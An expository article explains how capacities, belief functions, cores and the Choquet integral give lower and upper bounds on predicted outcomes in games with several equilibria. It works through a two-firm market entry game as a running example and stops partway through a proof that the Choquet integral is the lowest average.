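# Choquet integrals and capacities for predicting outcomes when equilibrium selection is unknown

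## Games with several equilibria and no known rule for choosing among them

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game, in its simplest form, consists of a list of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. Economists usually predict that players will settle on an equilibrium. This prediction is definite when a game has exactly one equilibrium, but many games have several. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to open in a small town, where either could make money alone but neither could if both opened. There are then two equilibria, one in which only the first firm opens and one in which only the second does, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one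 to the other.

An analyst may want to know how often the first firm will open across many such towns. The analyst can average over the features of the game that are unobserved, but without a rule for how the players arrive at one equilibrium rather than another, the result is a range instead of a single number. The Choquet integral, which extends the expected value of ordinary probability theory, can be used to compute the two ends of that range.

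Those hidden features are the unobservables, written u. The players know them, but the analyst knows only their probability distribution. Firms' costs are the usual example. For each value of u, the analyst can work out which outcomes are equilibria. These outcomes form the prediction set, written G(u) in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models* (Epstein, Kaido and Seo, 2016). If G(u) contains one outcome, that outcome is the prediction. If it contains more, the prediction is set-valued, and the model implies only that the outcome will be one of these.

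The selection rule is whatever determines which equilibrium occurs in each actual town, perhaps habit, which firm got there first, or what each firm expects of the other. *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria* (Galichon and Henry, 2011) defines it as a probability distribution over outcomes, one for each u, that puts all its weight inside G(u). A rule can therefore be as crude as always choosing the first firm, but it can also be a coin toss or depend on costs that the analyst never sees.

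### An entry game with two firms

Two firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Entering is coded as 1 and staying out as 0, so (1,0) means that firm 1 enters and firm 2 does not. A firm alone in the market has revenue of 0.8. If both enter, each has revenue of 0.3. Entering costs firm 1 c₁ and firm 2 c₂, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Both firms know both costs. The analyst knows only that the costs are independent and uniform on 0 to 1, so u = (c₁, c₂) is a random point in the unit square, and the probability of any region is its area.

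What a firm should do depends first on its own cost:

- Below 0.3 (probability 0.3), entry pays whatever the rival does, because even the shared revenue covers the cost.
- Between 0.3 and 0.8 (probability 0.5), entry pays only if the rival stays out.
- Above 0.8 (probability 0.2), entry never pays.

Crossing the two firms' costs gives nine regions. Each cell below holds the equilibrium outcome and the probability of the region. (Costs that fall exactly on a boundary have probability zero.)

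| | c₂ below 0.3 | c₂ from 0.3 to 0.8 | c₂ above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c₁ below 0.3** | (1,1): 0.09 | (1,0): 0.15 | (1,0): 0.06 |
| **c₁ from 0.3 to 0.8** | (0,1): 0.15 | (1,0) or (0,1): 0.25 | (1,0): 0.10 |
| **c₁ above 0.8** | (0,1): 0.06 | (0,1): 0.10 | (0,0): 0.04 |

In the top middle cell, firm 1 enters whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2, whose cost is above 0.3, does better to stay out. The same reasoning gives the outcome in every cell except the centre one. There, (1,0) is an equilibrium because firm 1 earns 0.8 − c₁, which is positive, and firm 2 would lose money by entering. By symmetry, (0,1) is also an equilibrium. The other two outcomes are not equilibria, because at (1,1) both firms lose money and either would rather leave, and at (0,0) either would gain by entering alone. If firms may randomise, the centre cell has a third equilibrium, but the probabilities here count only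 pure equilibria, in which each firm takes a definite action.

Summed over the cells, the probability that the outcome must be (1,1) is 0.09. The corresponding probabilities are 0.31 for (1,0), 0.31 for (0,1) and 0.04 for (0,0). With the remaining probability of 0.25, the outcome may be either (1,0) or (0,1).

### What the average outcome can be

To speak of an average, the analyst has to attach a number to each outcome. Call this assignment the outcome function, f. It might be the count of entrants, or some measure of welfare, or simply 1 if firm 1 enters and 0 if it does not. If π(y | u) is the probability with which the selection rule picks outcome y when the unobservables are u, then

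average of f = E[ Σ π(y | u) f(y) ],

where the sum runs over the outcomes y in G(u) and the expectation E is over u. The analyst knows everything in this expression except π.

In the entry game all the ignorance about π boils down to one number. Let s be the share of the central square, by probability, in which the rule picks (1,0). Then

average of f = 0.09 f(1,1) + 0.31 f(1,0) + 0.31 f(0,1) + 0.04 f(0,0) + 0.25 [ s f(1,0) + (1 − s) f(0,1) ].

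If f counts the entrants, its average does not depend on s, because exactly one firm enters in the central square whichever equilibrium the firms play. That average is 2 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.87 = 1.05 firms.

Firm 1 enters in a fraction 0.40 + 0.25s of all markets, where s is the share of contested markets it enters. A rule that always favours firm 2 gives 0.40, and one that always favours firm 1 gives 0.65. Choosing the firm with the lower cost gives 0.525, as does tossing a fair coin. Other rules can give any value in between. For example, if firm 1 enters contested markets only when its cost is below 0.4, s is 0.2 and the fraction is 0.45. The model therefore implies only that firm 1 enters between 40 and 65 per cent of the time.

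The range arises because the rule by which firms choose among equilibria is unknown. The analyst in this example already knows the distribution of costs exactly, so a larger sample of costs would not narrow the range. Wang (2024) notes in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria* that, in a related class of games, without an assumption about selection, every outcome in the predicted set is an equally reasonable prediction. The midpoint of the range is likewise not a best guess, and spreading probability evenly over the range would amount to an assumption about how firms choose equilibria.

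### How economists came to the problem

Epstein and colleagues trace the study of incomplete models, which give no single probabilistic prediction even when all their parameters are known, to Abraham Wald's 1950 work on systems with fewer equations than variables to explain. In games, the problem emerged in the 1980s, when econometricians generally required a model to yield exactly one outcome for each value of the unobservables, a requirement they called coherency. In 1984 Paul Bjorn and Quang Vuong, who were modelling whether a husband and wife each take a job, noticed a problem with this requirement. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, explains that it forces at least one player's action to have no effect on the other's payoff. In the entry game, at least one firm would then earn as much beside a rival as it does alone, which removes the competition the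 model was meant to describe.

Jovanovic (1989), in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria*, posed the general question of what such models imply for data. His example is an entry game between two firms. A firm that enters earns θ minus its cost if the other firm also enters, and loses its cost if it enters alone. Costs are again uniform on 0 to 1. Both firms staying out is always an equilibrium. Both entering is also an equilibrium when both costs are below θ, which happens with probability θ². The probability that both enter can therefore be anything from 0 to θ².

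The example also shows why one cannot simply infer the selection rule from past data. De Paula (2012) points out in *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* that the data identify only the product λθ², where λ is the probability that firms choose to enter when both equilibria exist. If both firms enter in 16 per cent of markets, θ could be 0.4, with firms always entering when both equilibria exist (λ = 1), or 0.8, with firms entering in a quarter of those cases (λ = 0.25).

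Around the same time, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss were fitting entry games to real markets, including car dealerships, and the game above is based directly on their two-firm game. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, then distinguished two defects that earlier writers had tended to confuse. A model is incoherent if it admits no outcome for some values of the unobservables, and incomplete if it admits several. If one firm preferred to enter together and the other preferred to enter alone, some pairs of costs would leave no pure equilibrium. In the entry game with costs on the unit square, every cell of the table contains at least one outcome, so the model is coherent, though still incomplete. Tamer showed that one can still learn from an incomplete model. The game is still the textbook case, and is the first example in *Indirect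 inference in incomplete and partially identified econometric models* (2026).

### Ways of getting back to a single number

The most direct remedy is to assume that players always choose a particular equilibrium. In his 1992 study of airlines, Steven Berry tried two versions, one in which the incumbent moves first and one in which the most profitable firm does. In the running example, the first gives 0.65 if firm 1 is the incumbent and the second gives 0.525, so the result depends heavily on the assumption. Molinari cites Berry's results as a case where the choice of rule visibly affects the estimates.

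Assuming a single equilibrium when there are several can do worse damage. In *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, Blevins and Jeong (2026) simulated 500 data sets from a two-firm game of entry and exit with several equilibria. The simulated firms played an asymmetric equilibrium that favoured one of them. An estimator based on the assumption of a single equilibrium settled on a different, symmetric one and did not recover the correct equilibrium in any of the 500 data sets.

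A more flexible approach is to estimate the selection rule along with the payoffs. Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, do this by computing all the equilibria of a game, which gives them a complete model that can be simulated. Jovanovic's example shows that data alone are not enough to estimate both, so they have to restrict the form of the rule. De Paula warns that a mistake in this restriction will probably distort the payoff estimates too.

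Another approach is to study something that is the same in every equilibrium. Bresnahan and Reiss, and later Berry, did this by studying the number of entrants and ignoring their identities. In the running example, that number is the 1.05. The approach works well when it answers the analyst's question, but it discards information and works only in certain games. With more firms and larger differences among them, even the number of entrants can vary from one equilibrium to another. In Jovanovic's game the approach fails completely, because the two outcomes that must be combined are the only two that ever occur. The combined event therefore has probability one, and the analyst learns nothing from it.

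### Why an analyst might leave the rule free

Game theorists have no agreed theory of equilibrium selection. Roger Myerson, whom de Paula quotes, argued in 1991 that anything that draws players' attention to one equilibrium can make them all expect it and so bring it about. Predicting which equilibrium they will play would then require understanding "the psychology of human perception and the cultural background of the players".

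Some economists, however, hold that players gravitate to equilibria that are better for everyone, or to ones that are less risky to play. A settled population may also develop a convention of playing the same equilibrium every time. These ideas are reasonable, but how much they help varies. In the central square of the entry game, neither equilibrium is better for both firms, because each firm prefers the one in which it has the market to itself. Risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium where players would lose more by deviating, predicts that the lower-cost firm enters. But actual firms may not behave that way when the higher-cost firm has been in the town for thirty years.

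The second reason concerns policy and seems stronger. Suppose that past data show firm 1 entering 60 per cent of markets, and that the analyst is confident of the costs and revenues. Then s must have been 0.8. A government now offers a subsidy to entrants. The model does not imply that s will stay at 0.8, and the announcement itself might change what firms expect of each other. De Paula quotes a 2007 paper by Ariel Pakes, Michael Ostrovsky and Berry on the same point, that data can reveal which equilibrium firms played in the past but not which one will follow a new policy. Many applied studies still assume that the selection rule stays the same. Canen and Song (2020), in *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models*, call this assumption reasonable for small policy changes but "not innocuous".

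How much equilibrium selection matters depends on what one wants to predict. Blevins and Jeong applied an entry subsidy to 10,000 versions of their game and looked at the cases where several stable equilibria (roughly, ones that a small disturbance does not upset) could follow. In at least nine-tenths of these cases, the predicted share of time with both firms in the market was the same in every stable equilibrium. The predicted share of time with firm 1 in the market differed by about 0.80 in the median case. In the running example, too, the equilibria have the same number of entrants but differ in which firms enter. Blevins and Jeong assume two symmetric firms, though, and caution that the totals may differ across equilibria if the firms are not symmetric.

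*Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2003) studies US airlines without making any assumption about equilibrium selection. This can produce wide ranges of answers, and Canen and Song complain that allowing for every equilibrium may leave sets "too large for meaningful policy analysis". The approach also takes more computation. With two firms, one can find both ends of the range by examining a single square, but ten potential entrants have 1,024 possible outcomes, and the prediction sets can overlap in many ways.

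## Capacities and their conjugates

When prediction sets overlap, an analyst can still calculate, for any event A, meaning any set of outcomes, how often the outcome must fall in A whichever equilibrium the players choose, and how often it could. In the entry game, let A contain only (1,0). The outcome must be (1,0) with probability 0.31. It could also be (1,0) in the central square of the cost table, which has probability 0.25, so (1,0) could happen with probability 0.31 + 0.25 = 0.56.

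A capacity can record the "must" number for every event at once. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, define it as a function ν that assigns each set of outcomes a number from 0 to 1 and satisfies two conditions:

- ν is 0 on the empty set and 1 on the set of all outcomes.
- If B contains A, then ν(B) is at least ν(A).

An ordinary probability meets both conditions. It is also additive, which means that the probabilities of two events with no outcome in common add up to the probability that one or the other happens. A capacity need not be additive. For a game, the capacity is

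ν(A) = probability that G(u) lies inside A,

where G(u) is the prediction set. The conjugate capacity ν* gives the "could" number. An outcome in A could occur unless the outcome must lie outside A, so

ν*(A) = 1 − ν(complement of A) = probability that G(u) contains at least one outcome in A.

The complement of {(1,0)} contains the other three outcomes and has capacity 0.31 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.44, so ν*({(1,0)}) = 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, as before. The same arithmetic gives the other rows below.

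| Event | Outcomes in it | ν (must happen) | ν* (could happen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only firm 1 enters | (1,0) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Only firm 2 enters | (0,1) | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Both enter | (1,1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Neither enters | (0,0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Firm 1 enters | (1,0), (1,1) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Firm 2 stays out | (1,0), (0,0) | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Exactly one enters | (1,0), (0,1) | 0.87 | 0.87 |

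The two columns have the same value when the choice of equilibrium does not affect whether the event happens. For "firm 1 enters", the values are 0.40 and 0.65, the ends of the range found earlier by varying the selection rule.

The table also shows how additivity fails. The capacity of "exactly one enters" is 0.87, but the capacities of its two outcomes add up to only 0.62. The missing 0.25 is the probability of the central square, where exactly one firm is certain to enter but it is not certain which. The conjugate has the opposite problem. It counts the central square twice, so its values for the two outcomes, 0.56 each, add up to 1.12.

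Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, also distinguish what could arise from what must arise, and they extend the distinction to games in which firms randomise. In their example the market has two possible states. In the first, either firm may enter alone, or both may randomise. In the second, both firms enter for certain. The event of interest is that at least one firm enters for certain. This could arise in either state, so the probability that it could arise is 1. It need not arise in the first state, because both firms may randomise, so the probability that it must arise is the probability of the second state.

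The conjugate of ν* is ν, so either function can be computed from the other. Computing ν* at a single event requires the value of ν at the complement of that event, so knowing that ν({(1,0)}) is 0.31 is not enough to find ν*({(1,0)}).

The upper and lower capacities each determine the other, so papers differ in which one they call "the capacity". Galichon and Henry use the upper one. In Jovanovic's game, both firms staying out is always an equilibrium and both entering is a second one with probability θ², so the upper capacity is 1 for staying out and θ² for entering. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, use the lower one, which for the same game would be 1 − θ² for staying out and 0 for entering.

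### The capacity of a single game

The reason for ν's form is easiest to see in a single town with known costs. Suppose the analyst learns that c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is 0.6, so both (1,0) and (0,1) are equilibria. The capacity of this one game, written ν_u, is 1 for every event that contains both equilibria and 0 for every other event. Its conjugate is 1 for every event that contains at least one of them and 0 for the rest. Of the 16 events that four outcomes can form, ν_u is 1 on four and its conjugate is 1 on twelve.

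ν_u is 0 for (1,0), 0 for (0,1) and 1 for the pair. Epstein and Patel (2026), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, use an all-or-nothing capacity for a different problem, where the analyst sees what people chose but not the menus they chose from. They call it complete ignorance because the analyst is certain that the menu is on some list but knows nothing about which one it is.

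If a game has one equilibrium, ν_u and its conjugate are the same ordinary probability, which puts all its weight on that outcome.

Now let the costs vary again. For a fixed event A, ν_u(A) is 1 when G(u) lies inside A and 0 otherwise. The average of such a variable is the probability that it equals 1, so

ν(A) = E[ν_u(A)],

and the same holds for the conjugates. The capacity of the whole population of towns is therefore an average of all-or-nothing capacities, one for each town. This step needs every game to have at least one equilibrium. An empty prediction set lies inside every event, including the empty one, so ν(∅) would be positive and ν would no longer be a capacity.

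### Masses and belief functions

Many different costs lead to the same prediction set, and one can group them. Let m(K), the mass of K, be the probability that the prediction set is exactly K. The entry game has five prediction sets with positive mass: 0.31 for {(1,0)}, 0.31 for {(0,1)}, 0.09 for {(1,1)}, 0.04 for {(0,0)} and 0.25 for the pair {(1,0), (0,1)}. The average then becomes a sum:

ν(A) = sum of m(K) over all K inside A,

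ν*(A) = sum of m(K) over all K that share an outcome with A.

A capacity is a belief function if it can be written in the first way with nonnegative masses. Grabisch and Lorenzini call its conjugate a plausibility function. Any game in which every u has an equilibrium gives a belief function, because the masses are probabilities. Conversely, given any belief function ν, if one draws a set K at random with probability m(K), the probability that K lies inside A is ν(A).

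If an analyst has ν but not the masses, a formula known as Möbius inversion recovers them. For a single outcome the mass equals the capacity. For a pair, one subtracts what the single outcomes already account for:

m({(1,0), (0,1)}) = 0.87 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.25.

With three outcomes, subtracting the capacities of the three pairs removes each single outcome twice, so one has to add the single outcomes back once. For the set {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)}, the capacity is 0.96, the pairs have capacities of 0.87, 0.40 and 0.40, and the single outcomes have 0.31, 0.31 and 0.09. The mass is 0.96 − 1.67 + 0.71 = 0, as it should be, because no costs make all three outcomes equilibria. The general rule is

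m(A) = sum over all B inside A of (−1)^k ν(B),

where k is the number of outcomes in A that are not in B.

So ν determines exactly how often each prediction set occurs, but not which costs lead to it. The missing information doesn't matter when the outcome function f depends only on who enters. But if f were the firms' total profit, it would also depend on costs, and ν alone would not be enough to find its average.

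### 2-monotone capacities

Belief functions have a weaker property that does much of the work in the theory. A capacity is 2-monotone, or convex, if for all events A and B

ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B),

where A ∪ B contains the outcomes in either event and A ∩ B those in both. An ordinary probability satisfies this with equality.

The capacity of a game satisfies this inequality because it holds in each town and averaging over towns preserves it. In a single town, if A and B both contain the whole prediction set, so do A ∪ B and A ∩ B, and both sides are 2. If only one of them contains it, A ∪ B contains it and A ∩ B does not, so both sides are 1. If neither contains it, the right side is 0 and the left side is at least 0. After averaging, the difference between the two sides is the probability that G(u) fits inside A ∪ B but inside neither A nor B. With A = {(1,0)} and B = {(0,1)},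 this probability is again 0.25.

Belief functions satisfy similar inequalities for three events, four events and so on, which is why some authors call them totally monotone. Not every 2-monotone capacity satisfies these further inequalities. Suppose someone thinks that four outcomes are equally likely, but allows the probability of any event to be off by up to 0.1. The lowest probabilities are then 0.15 for any one outcome, 0.40 for any two, 0.65 for any three and 1 for all four. Epstein and Patel list capacities of this kind among those that are 2-monotone but need not be belief functions. By Möbius inversion, the mass of a set of three outcomes would be 0.65 − 3 × 0.40 + 3 × 0.15 = −0.10. A game with unknown equilibrium selection could not produce these numbers, because no prediction set can occur with a negative probability.

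### The core

The core of ν is the set of all ordinary probability distributions p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where ν(A) is the amount a coalition A can earn by itself, and the core is the set of ways to divide the total that give every coalition at least that amount. Here, the players in the cooperative game correspond to outcomes rather than firms.

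In the entry game, the capacities of the single outcomes and of the pair leave little freedom. The core consists of the distributions with

- probability 0.04 on (0,0),
- probability 0.09 on (1,1),
- probability p on (1,0), where p is anything from 0.31 to 0.56,
- probability 0.87 − p on (0,1).

The core is a line segment, like the one Kaido and Molinari derive for a two-firm entry game with general payoffs. To find its ends, one adds the outcomes one at a time, in any order, and gives each outcome the amount by which ν rises when it is added. Starting with (1,0) and then (0,1) gives 0.31 to the first and 0.87 − 0.31 = 0.56 to the second. Taking (0,1) first reverses the two numbers. Each of the 24 possible orders gives one of these two distributions. Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026) explain in their survey *Cooperative games with uncertainty* that this procedure finds all the corners of the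 core whenever the capacity is 2-monotone.

One could equally define the core by p(A) ≤ ν*(A) for every A, because p(A) ≥ ν(A) exactly when p(Aᶜ) ≤ ν*(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is the complement of A. *On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Cornet and Pintér, 2026) states this equivalence for general set functions.

The core contains exactly the outcome distributions that selection rules can produce. Under any rule, the outcome lies in A whenever all the equilibria do, so the probability of A is at least ν(A). It is less obvious that every distribution satisfying all these inequalities comes from some selection rule. Kaido and Molinari rely on a 1983 theorem by Zvi Artstein for this result.

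Epstein and Patel use a result that gives a shorter argument when there are finitely many outcomes, namely that the core of an average of 2-monotone capacities is the average of their cores. In the entry game, ν is an average of five all-or-nothing capacities, with the masses as weights. The core of each all-or-nothing capacity contains every distribution over the corresponding prediction set. To average these cores, one picks a distribution over each prediction set, as a selection rule does, and weights it by the set's mass. To get the distribution with p = 0.36, the rule must choose (1,0) in a fifth of the central square, because 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.36.

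A 2-monotone capacity ν also gives tight bounds. Epstein and Patel recall that ν(A) is the smallest probability that any distribution in the core assigns to A, so some distribution in the core attains each bound. The Choquet integral extends this from the probabilities of events to averages of f.

### Nearby ideas that are easy to confuse with capacities

An ordinary probability is the special case in which all the mass is on single outcomes. Then ν and ν* are equal, and the core contains one distribution. This would be the case in the entry game if the central square had probability zero.

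An arbitrary pair of lower and upper probabilities may have no probability between them. Suppes and Zanotti, in *Conditions on upper and lower probabilities to imply probabilities*, ask when one exists. Take three outcomes and let the lower probability be 0 for each single outcome, 0.8 for each pair and 1 for all three. The upper probabilities are then 0.2 for a single outcome and 1 for a pair. No lower probability exceeds its upper probability, and the lower probabilities form a capacity. But under any probability, the probabilities of the three pairs sum to 2, because each outcome belongs to two pairs. The lower probabilities require a sum of at least 2.4, so the core is empty. By the Bondareva–Shapley theorem, the core is empty exactly when nonnegative weights on events can give every outcome a total weight of 1 and make the weighted sum of capacities exceed 1. A belief function always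 has a nonempty core, so an analyst who builds ν from a game need not run this test.

Even a non-empty core can be larger than the original set of probabilities. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) states that the core is the largest set of probabilities with a given lower bound. Suppose an analyst knows that all contested towns follow the same custom, so that either firm 1 always gets the market or firm 2 always does. Only the two ends of the segment are then possible. Their lower bound is still ν, but the core of ν also contains every distribution in between, which the analyst has good reason to exclude. A capacity cannot represent this kind of knowledge about the selection rule.

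Possibility measures are closer relatives. A possibility measure gives an event the largest value among its outcomes, so its values at single outcomes determine all the others, as *Equilibrium under uncertainty with fuzzy payoff* (2020) explains. In the entry game, ν* is not a possibility measure, because its largest value among the outcomes in which firm 1 enters is 0.56, but its value for the event itself is 0.65. This happens because the game's prediction sets are not all nested. For example, neither {(1,0)} nor {(0,1)} contains the other. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) constructs the masses of a possibility measure on nested sets, each inside the next. Jovanovic's game does give a possibility measure, because its only prediction sets are "both stay out" and "both stay out or both enter", and the first lies inside the second.

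### From electrostatics to economics

The theory of capacities began with a question about Newtonian capacity, which measures how much electric charge a body can hold at a given voltage. One can approximate the capacity of a complicated shape from inside or from outside, and Marcel Brelot and Henri Cartan had stressed the importance of knowing whether the two approximations agree. Choquet (1954) set out to settle this in *Theory of capacities* and ended up studying non-additive set functions in general.

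Choquet found that Newtonian capacity satisfies the 2-monotone inequality with its sign reversed, and that this is the first of an infinite sequence of inequalities it satisfies. The conjugate ν* of a game satisfies them all too. Choquet introduced conjugates for set functions of this kind and showed that any function satisfying all the inequalities can be written as a mixture of simple ones, which led him to what he called a "remarkable probabilistic interpretation". Each simple function h has values between 0 and 1 and satisfies h(A ∪ B) = h(A) × h(B). Setting B equal to A gives h(A) = h(A)², so h can only be 0 or 1. For example, in a single game, let h(A) be 1 if A contains no equilibrium and 0 if it contains one. This h satisfies the equation because A ∪ B contains no equilibrium exactly when neither A nor B does. Mixing such functions amounts to averaging over u.

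Dempster (1967), in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, reached the same structure from statistics. He started with an ordinary probability on one space and a mapping that sends each point to a set of points in a second space, and studied the resulting upper and lower probabilities. In the entry game, the first space is the square of costs, the second is the set of four outcomes, and the mapping is G. Dempster also proposed a rule for combining several sources of information, which has no role in the equilibrium problem.

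Glenn Shafer's 1976 book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* turned this into a theory of how evidence supports belief and introduced the term "belief function." Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces the book back to Dempster's upper and lower probabilities and to his own dissertation on allocating belief. The name can mislead here, because a mass of 0.25 on the pair is a frequency of towns, not a degree of belief.

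In 1967, David Schmeidler studied when the core is non-empty in cooperative games with infinitely many players. In 1989, he used capacities to describe the beliefs of a person who distrusts any single probability, with 2-monotonicity corresponding to an aversion to that uncertainty. Epstein and Patel credit Galichon and Henry with first showing that such capacities are useful for models whose parameters the data cannot fully determine.

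### Is a non-additive probability incoherent?

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the standard argument against probabilities that are not additive. Someone who treats ν as betting odds would sell a ticket that pays $1 if only firm 1 enters for $0.31, and a similar ticket on firm 2 for $0.31. They would also buy, for $0.87, a ticket that pays $1 if exactly one firm enters. They receive $0.62 and pay $0.87, and the payouts cancel whichever firms enter, so they always lose $0.25.

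The argument is sound, but it applies to someone who bets at these prices, and the values of ν in the entry game are not betting prices. There, ν summarises a set of ordinary additive probabilities. The 0.31 for firm 1 comes from a selection rule that always favours firm 2, and the 0.31 for firm 2 comes from a rule that always favours firm 1. No single rule gives both numbers, so their sum need not be the probability of anything. Similarly, if two parties are certain to divide 87 seats and each is sure of at least 31, the two minimums need not add up to 87.

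Galichon and Henry mention earlier work that calls the non-additivity of a model's likelihood a "lack of coherency". Coherency here is econometricians' old requirement that each u have exactly one outcome, and failing it does not make a game's probabilities contradictory.

An analyst who had to bet on a town could choose any distribution in the core and quote additive odds from it. How someone should act when a decision depends on that choice is a separate problem, and there the capacity may have to represent a person's beliefs.

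## The Choquet integral as the lowest and highest average

Capacities bound the probabilities of events, but many quantities an analyst wants to predict take more than two values. Suppose a planner rates welfare in a town at 0 if neither firm enters, 2 if only firm 2 enters, 4 if only firm 1 enters and 5 if both enter. The planner wants to know the lowest and highest possible average welfare across towns.

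The Choquet integral uses the capacities of larger events because a sum over single outcomes can omit or double-count part of the cost table. Multiplying each rating by the capacity of its outcome and adding the results gives 0(0.04) + 2(0.31) + 4(0.31) + 5(0.09) = 2.31. This is too low because the capacities of single outcomes leave out the central square of the table, where welfare is at least 2 whichever firm enters. The same sum with the conjugate capacity is 3.81, which is too high because it includes that square twice.

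### Adding up layers

There are two ways to compute an ordinary expected value. Suppose the four outcomes, in order of welfare, have probabilities 0.04, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.09. The usual way is to weight each value by its probability:

2(0.40) + 4(0.47) + 5(0.09) = 3.13.

The other way is to build up welfare in layers. With probability 0.96 a town has welfare of at least 2, which gives a first layer of height 2. With probability 0.56 it has at least 4, which adds another 2, and with probability 0.09 it has 5, which adds 1 more:

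2(0.96) + 2(0.56) + 1(0.09) = 3.13.

Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, compare the two methods to filling the area under a curve with vertical or horizontal rectangles. Both methods give the same answer for an ordinary probability, but generally not for a capacity. The Choquet integral uses the horizontal layers.

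If f takes the values x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, its Choquet integral is

∫ f dν = x₁ + (x₂ − x₁) ν(f ≥ x₂) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) ν(f ≥ xₙ),

where ν(f ≥ x) is the capacity of the set of outcomes at which f is at least x. Cornet and Pintér give the formula in this form, which also works when some of the values are negative. For welfare in the entry game, the layers are as follows.

| Layer | Height | Outcomes that reach the top of it | ν | ν* |
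|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 2 | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | (1,0), (1,1) | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | (1,1) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The lower and upper averages are therefore

∫ f dν = 2(0.96) + 2(0.40) + 1(0.09) = 2.81,

∫ f dν* = 2(0.96) + 2(0.65) + 1(0.09) = 3.31.

A direct calculation gives the same values. If s is again the share of contested towns that firm 1 gets, average welfare is 2.81 + 0.5s, which runs from 2.81 to 3.31 as s goes from 0 to 1.

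Rearranging the sum also gives each value of f its own weight, equal to the fall in capacity from its level to the next. For the lower average, the weights are 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 on welfare 0, 0.96 − 0.40 = 0.56 on 2, 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31 on 4, and 0.09 on 5. They are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form an ordinary probability distribution, which is the end of the core where firm 2 gets every contested town. The Choquet integral is not linear in f because the weights depend on how f ranks the outcomes. If the planner preferred firm 2 to firm 1, the same formula would give the other end of the core.

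When the outcome is a price or a quantity, f may take infinitely many values, and the sum becomes an integral over all levels t:

∫ f dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ t) dt − ∫₋∞^0 [1 − ν(f ≥ t)] dt.

The first term adds the layers above zero. The second subtracts the layers below zero, each weighted by 1 minus its capacity. For example, if the town spends 3 on preparing the site whether or not anyone enters, net welfare is −3, −1, 1 or 2.

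- Above zero, there is a layer of height 1 with capacity 0.40 and another of height 1 with capacity 0.09, which together add 0.49.
- Between −1 and 0, the capacity is 0.40, so the shortfall is 0.60 and the layer subtracts 0.60.
- Between −3 and −1, the capacity is 0.96, so the shortfall is 0.04 and the layer, which has height 2, subtracts 0.08.

The total is 0.49 − 0.68 = −0.19, which is 2.81 − 3, as it should be.

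Adding a constant to f adds the same constant to the integral. Multiplying f by a positive number multiplies the integral by that number, so it does not matter whether the planner measures welfare in dollars or thousands of dollars. If f is at least as large as g at every outcome, the integral of f is at least as large as the integral of g.

### Getting the upper average from the lower one

Multiplying f by −1 is different, because it turns the best outcomes into the worst. The two integrals are related by

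∫ f dν* = −∫ (−f) dν.

To prove this when f has finitely many values, apply the layer formula to −f, whose values in increasing order are −xₙ, …, −x₁. The layer from −xᵢ to −xᵢ₋₁ has height xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁, and the outcomes that reach the top of it are those with f ≤ xᵢ₋₁. These are all the outcomes that do not have f ≥ xᵢ, so their capacity is 1 − ν*(f ≥ xᵢ). The integral of −f is then

−xₙ + sum of (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)[1 − ν*(f ≥ xᵢ)].

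The heights xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ sum to xₙ − x₁, so the expression simplifies to −x₁ − Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁) ν*(f ≥ xᵢ), which equals −∫ f dν*.

In the entry game, −f has the values −5, −4, −2 and 0. Welfare is at most 4 unless both firms enter, and that event has capacity 0.91. The capacity of welfare being at most 2 is 0.35, and of its being 0, 0.04. So

∫ (−f) dν = −5 + 1(0.91) + 2(0.35) + 2(0.04) = −3.31.

A program that computes lower averages can therefore compute upper averages as well. The sign of f matters, though, because the worst case is the upper average when f measures a harm such as traffic.

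### Why the integral is the lowest average

The layer formula gave the right answer in one example, and it does so for every game with finitely many outcomes, as long as every value of u has at least one equilibrium. The proof starts with a single town, then covers all towns, selection rules and finally the core.

Take a single town with unobservables u, and let M(u) be the smallest value of f among its equilibria. The all-or-nothing capacity ν_u gives the event f ≥ t a value of 1 if every equilibrium has f at least t, which is the case exactly when t is no greater than M(u). Otherwise it gives the event 0. The layer formula therefore counts every layer up to M(u) in full and nothing above it, so

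∫ f dν_u = M(u).

In the town with costs of 0.5 and 0.6, the equilibria have welfare 4 and 2. Only the layer from 0 to 2 counts, so the integral is 2.

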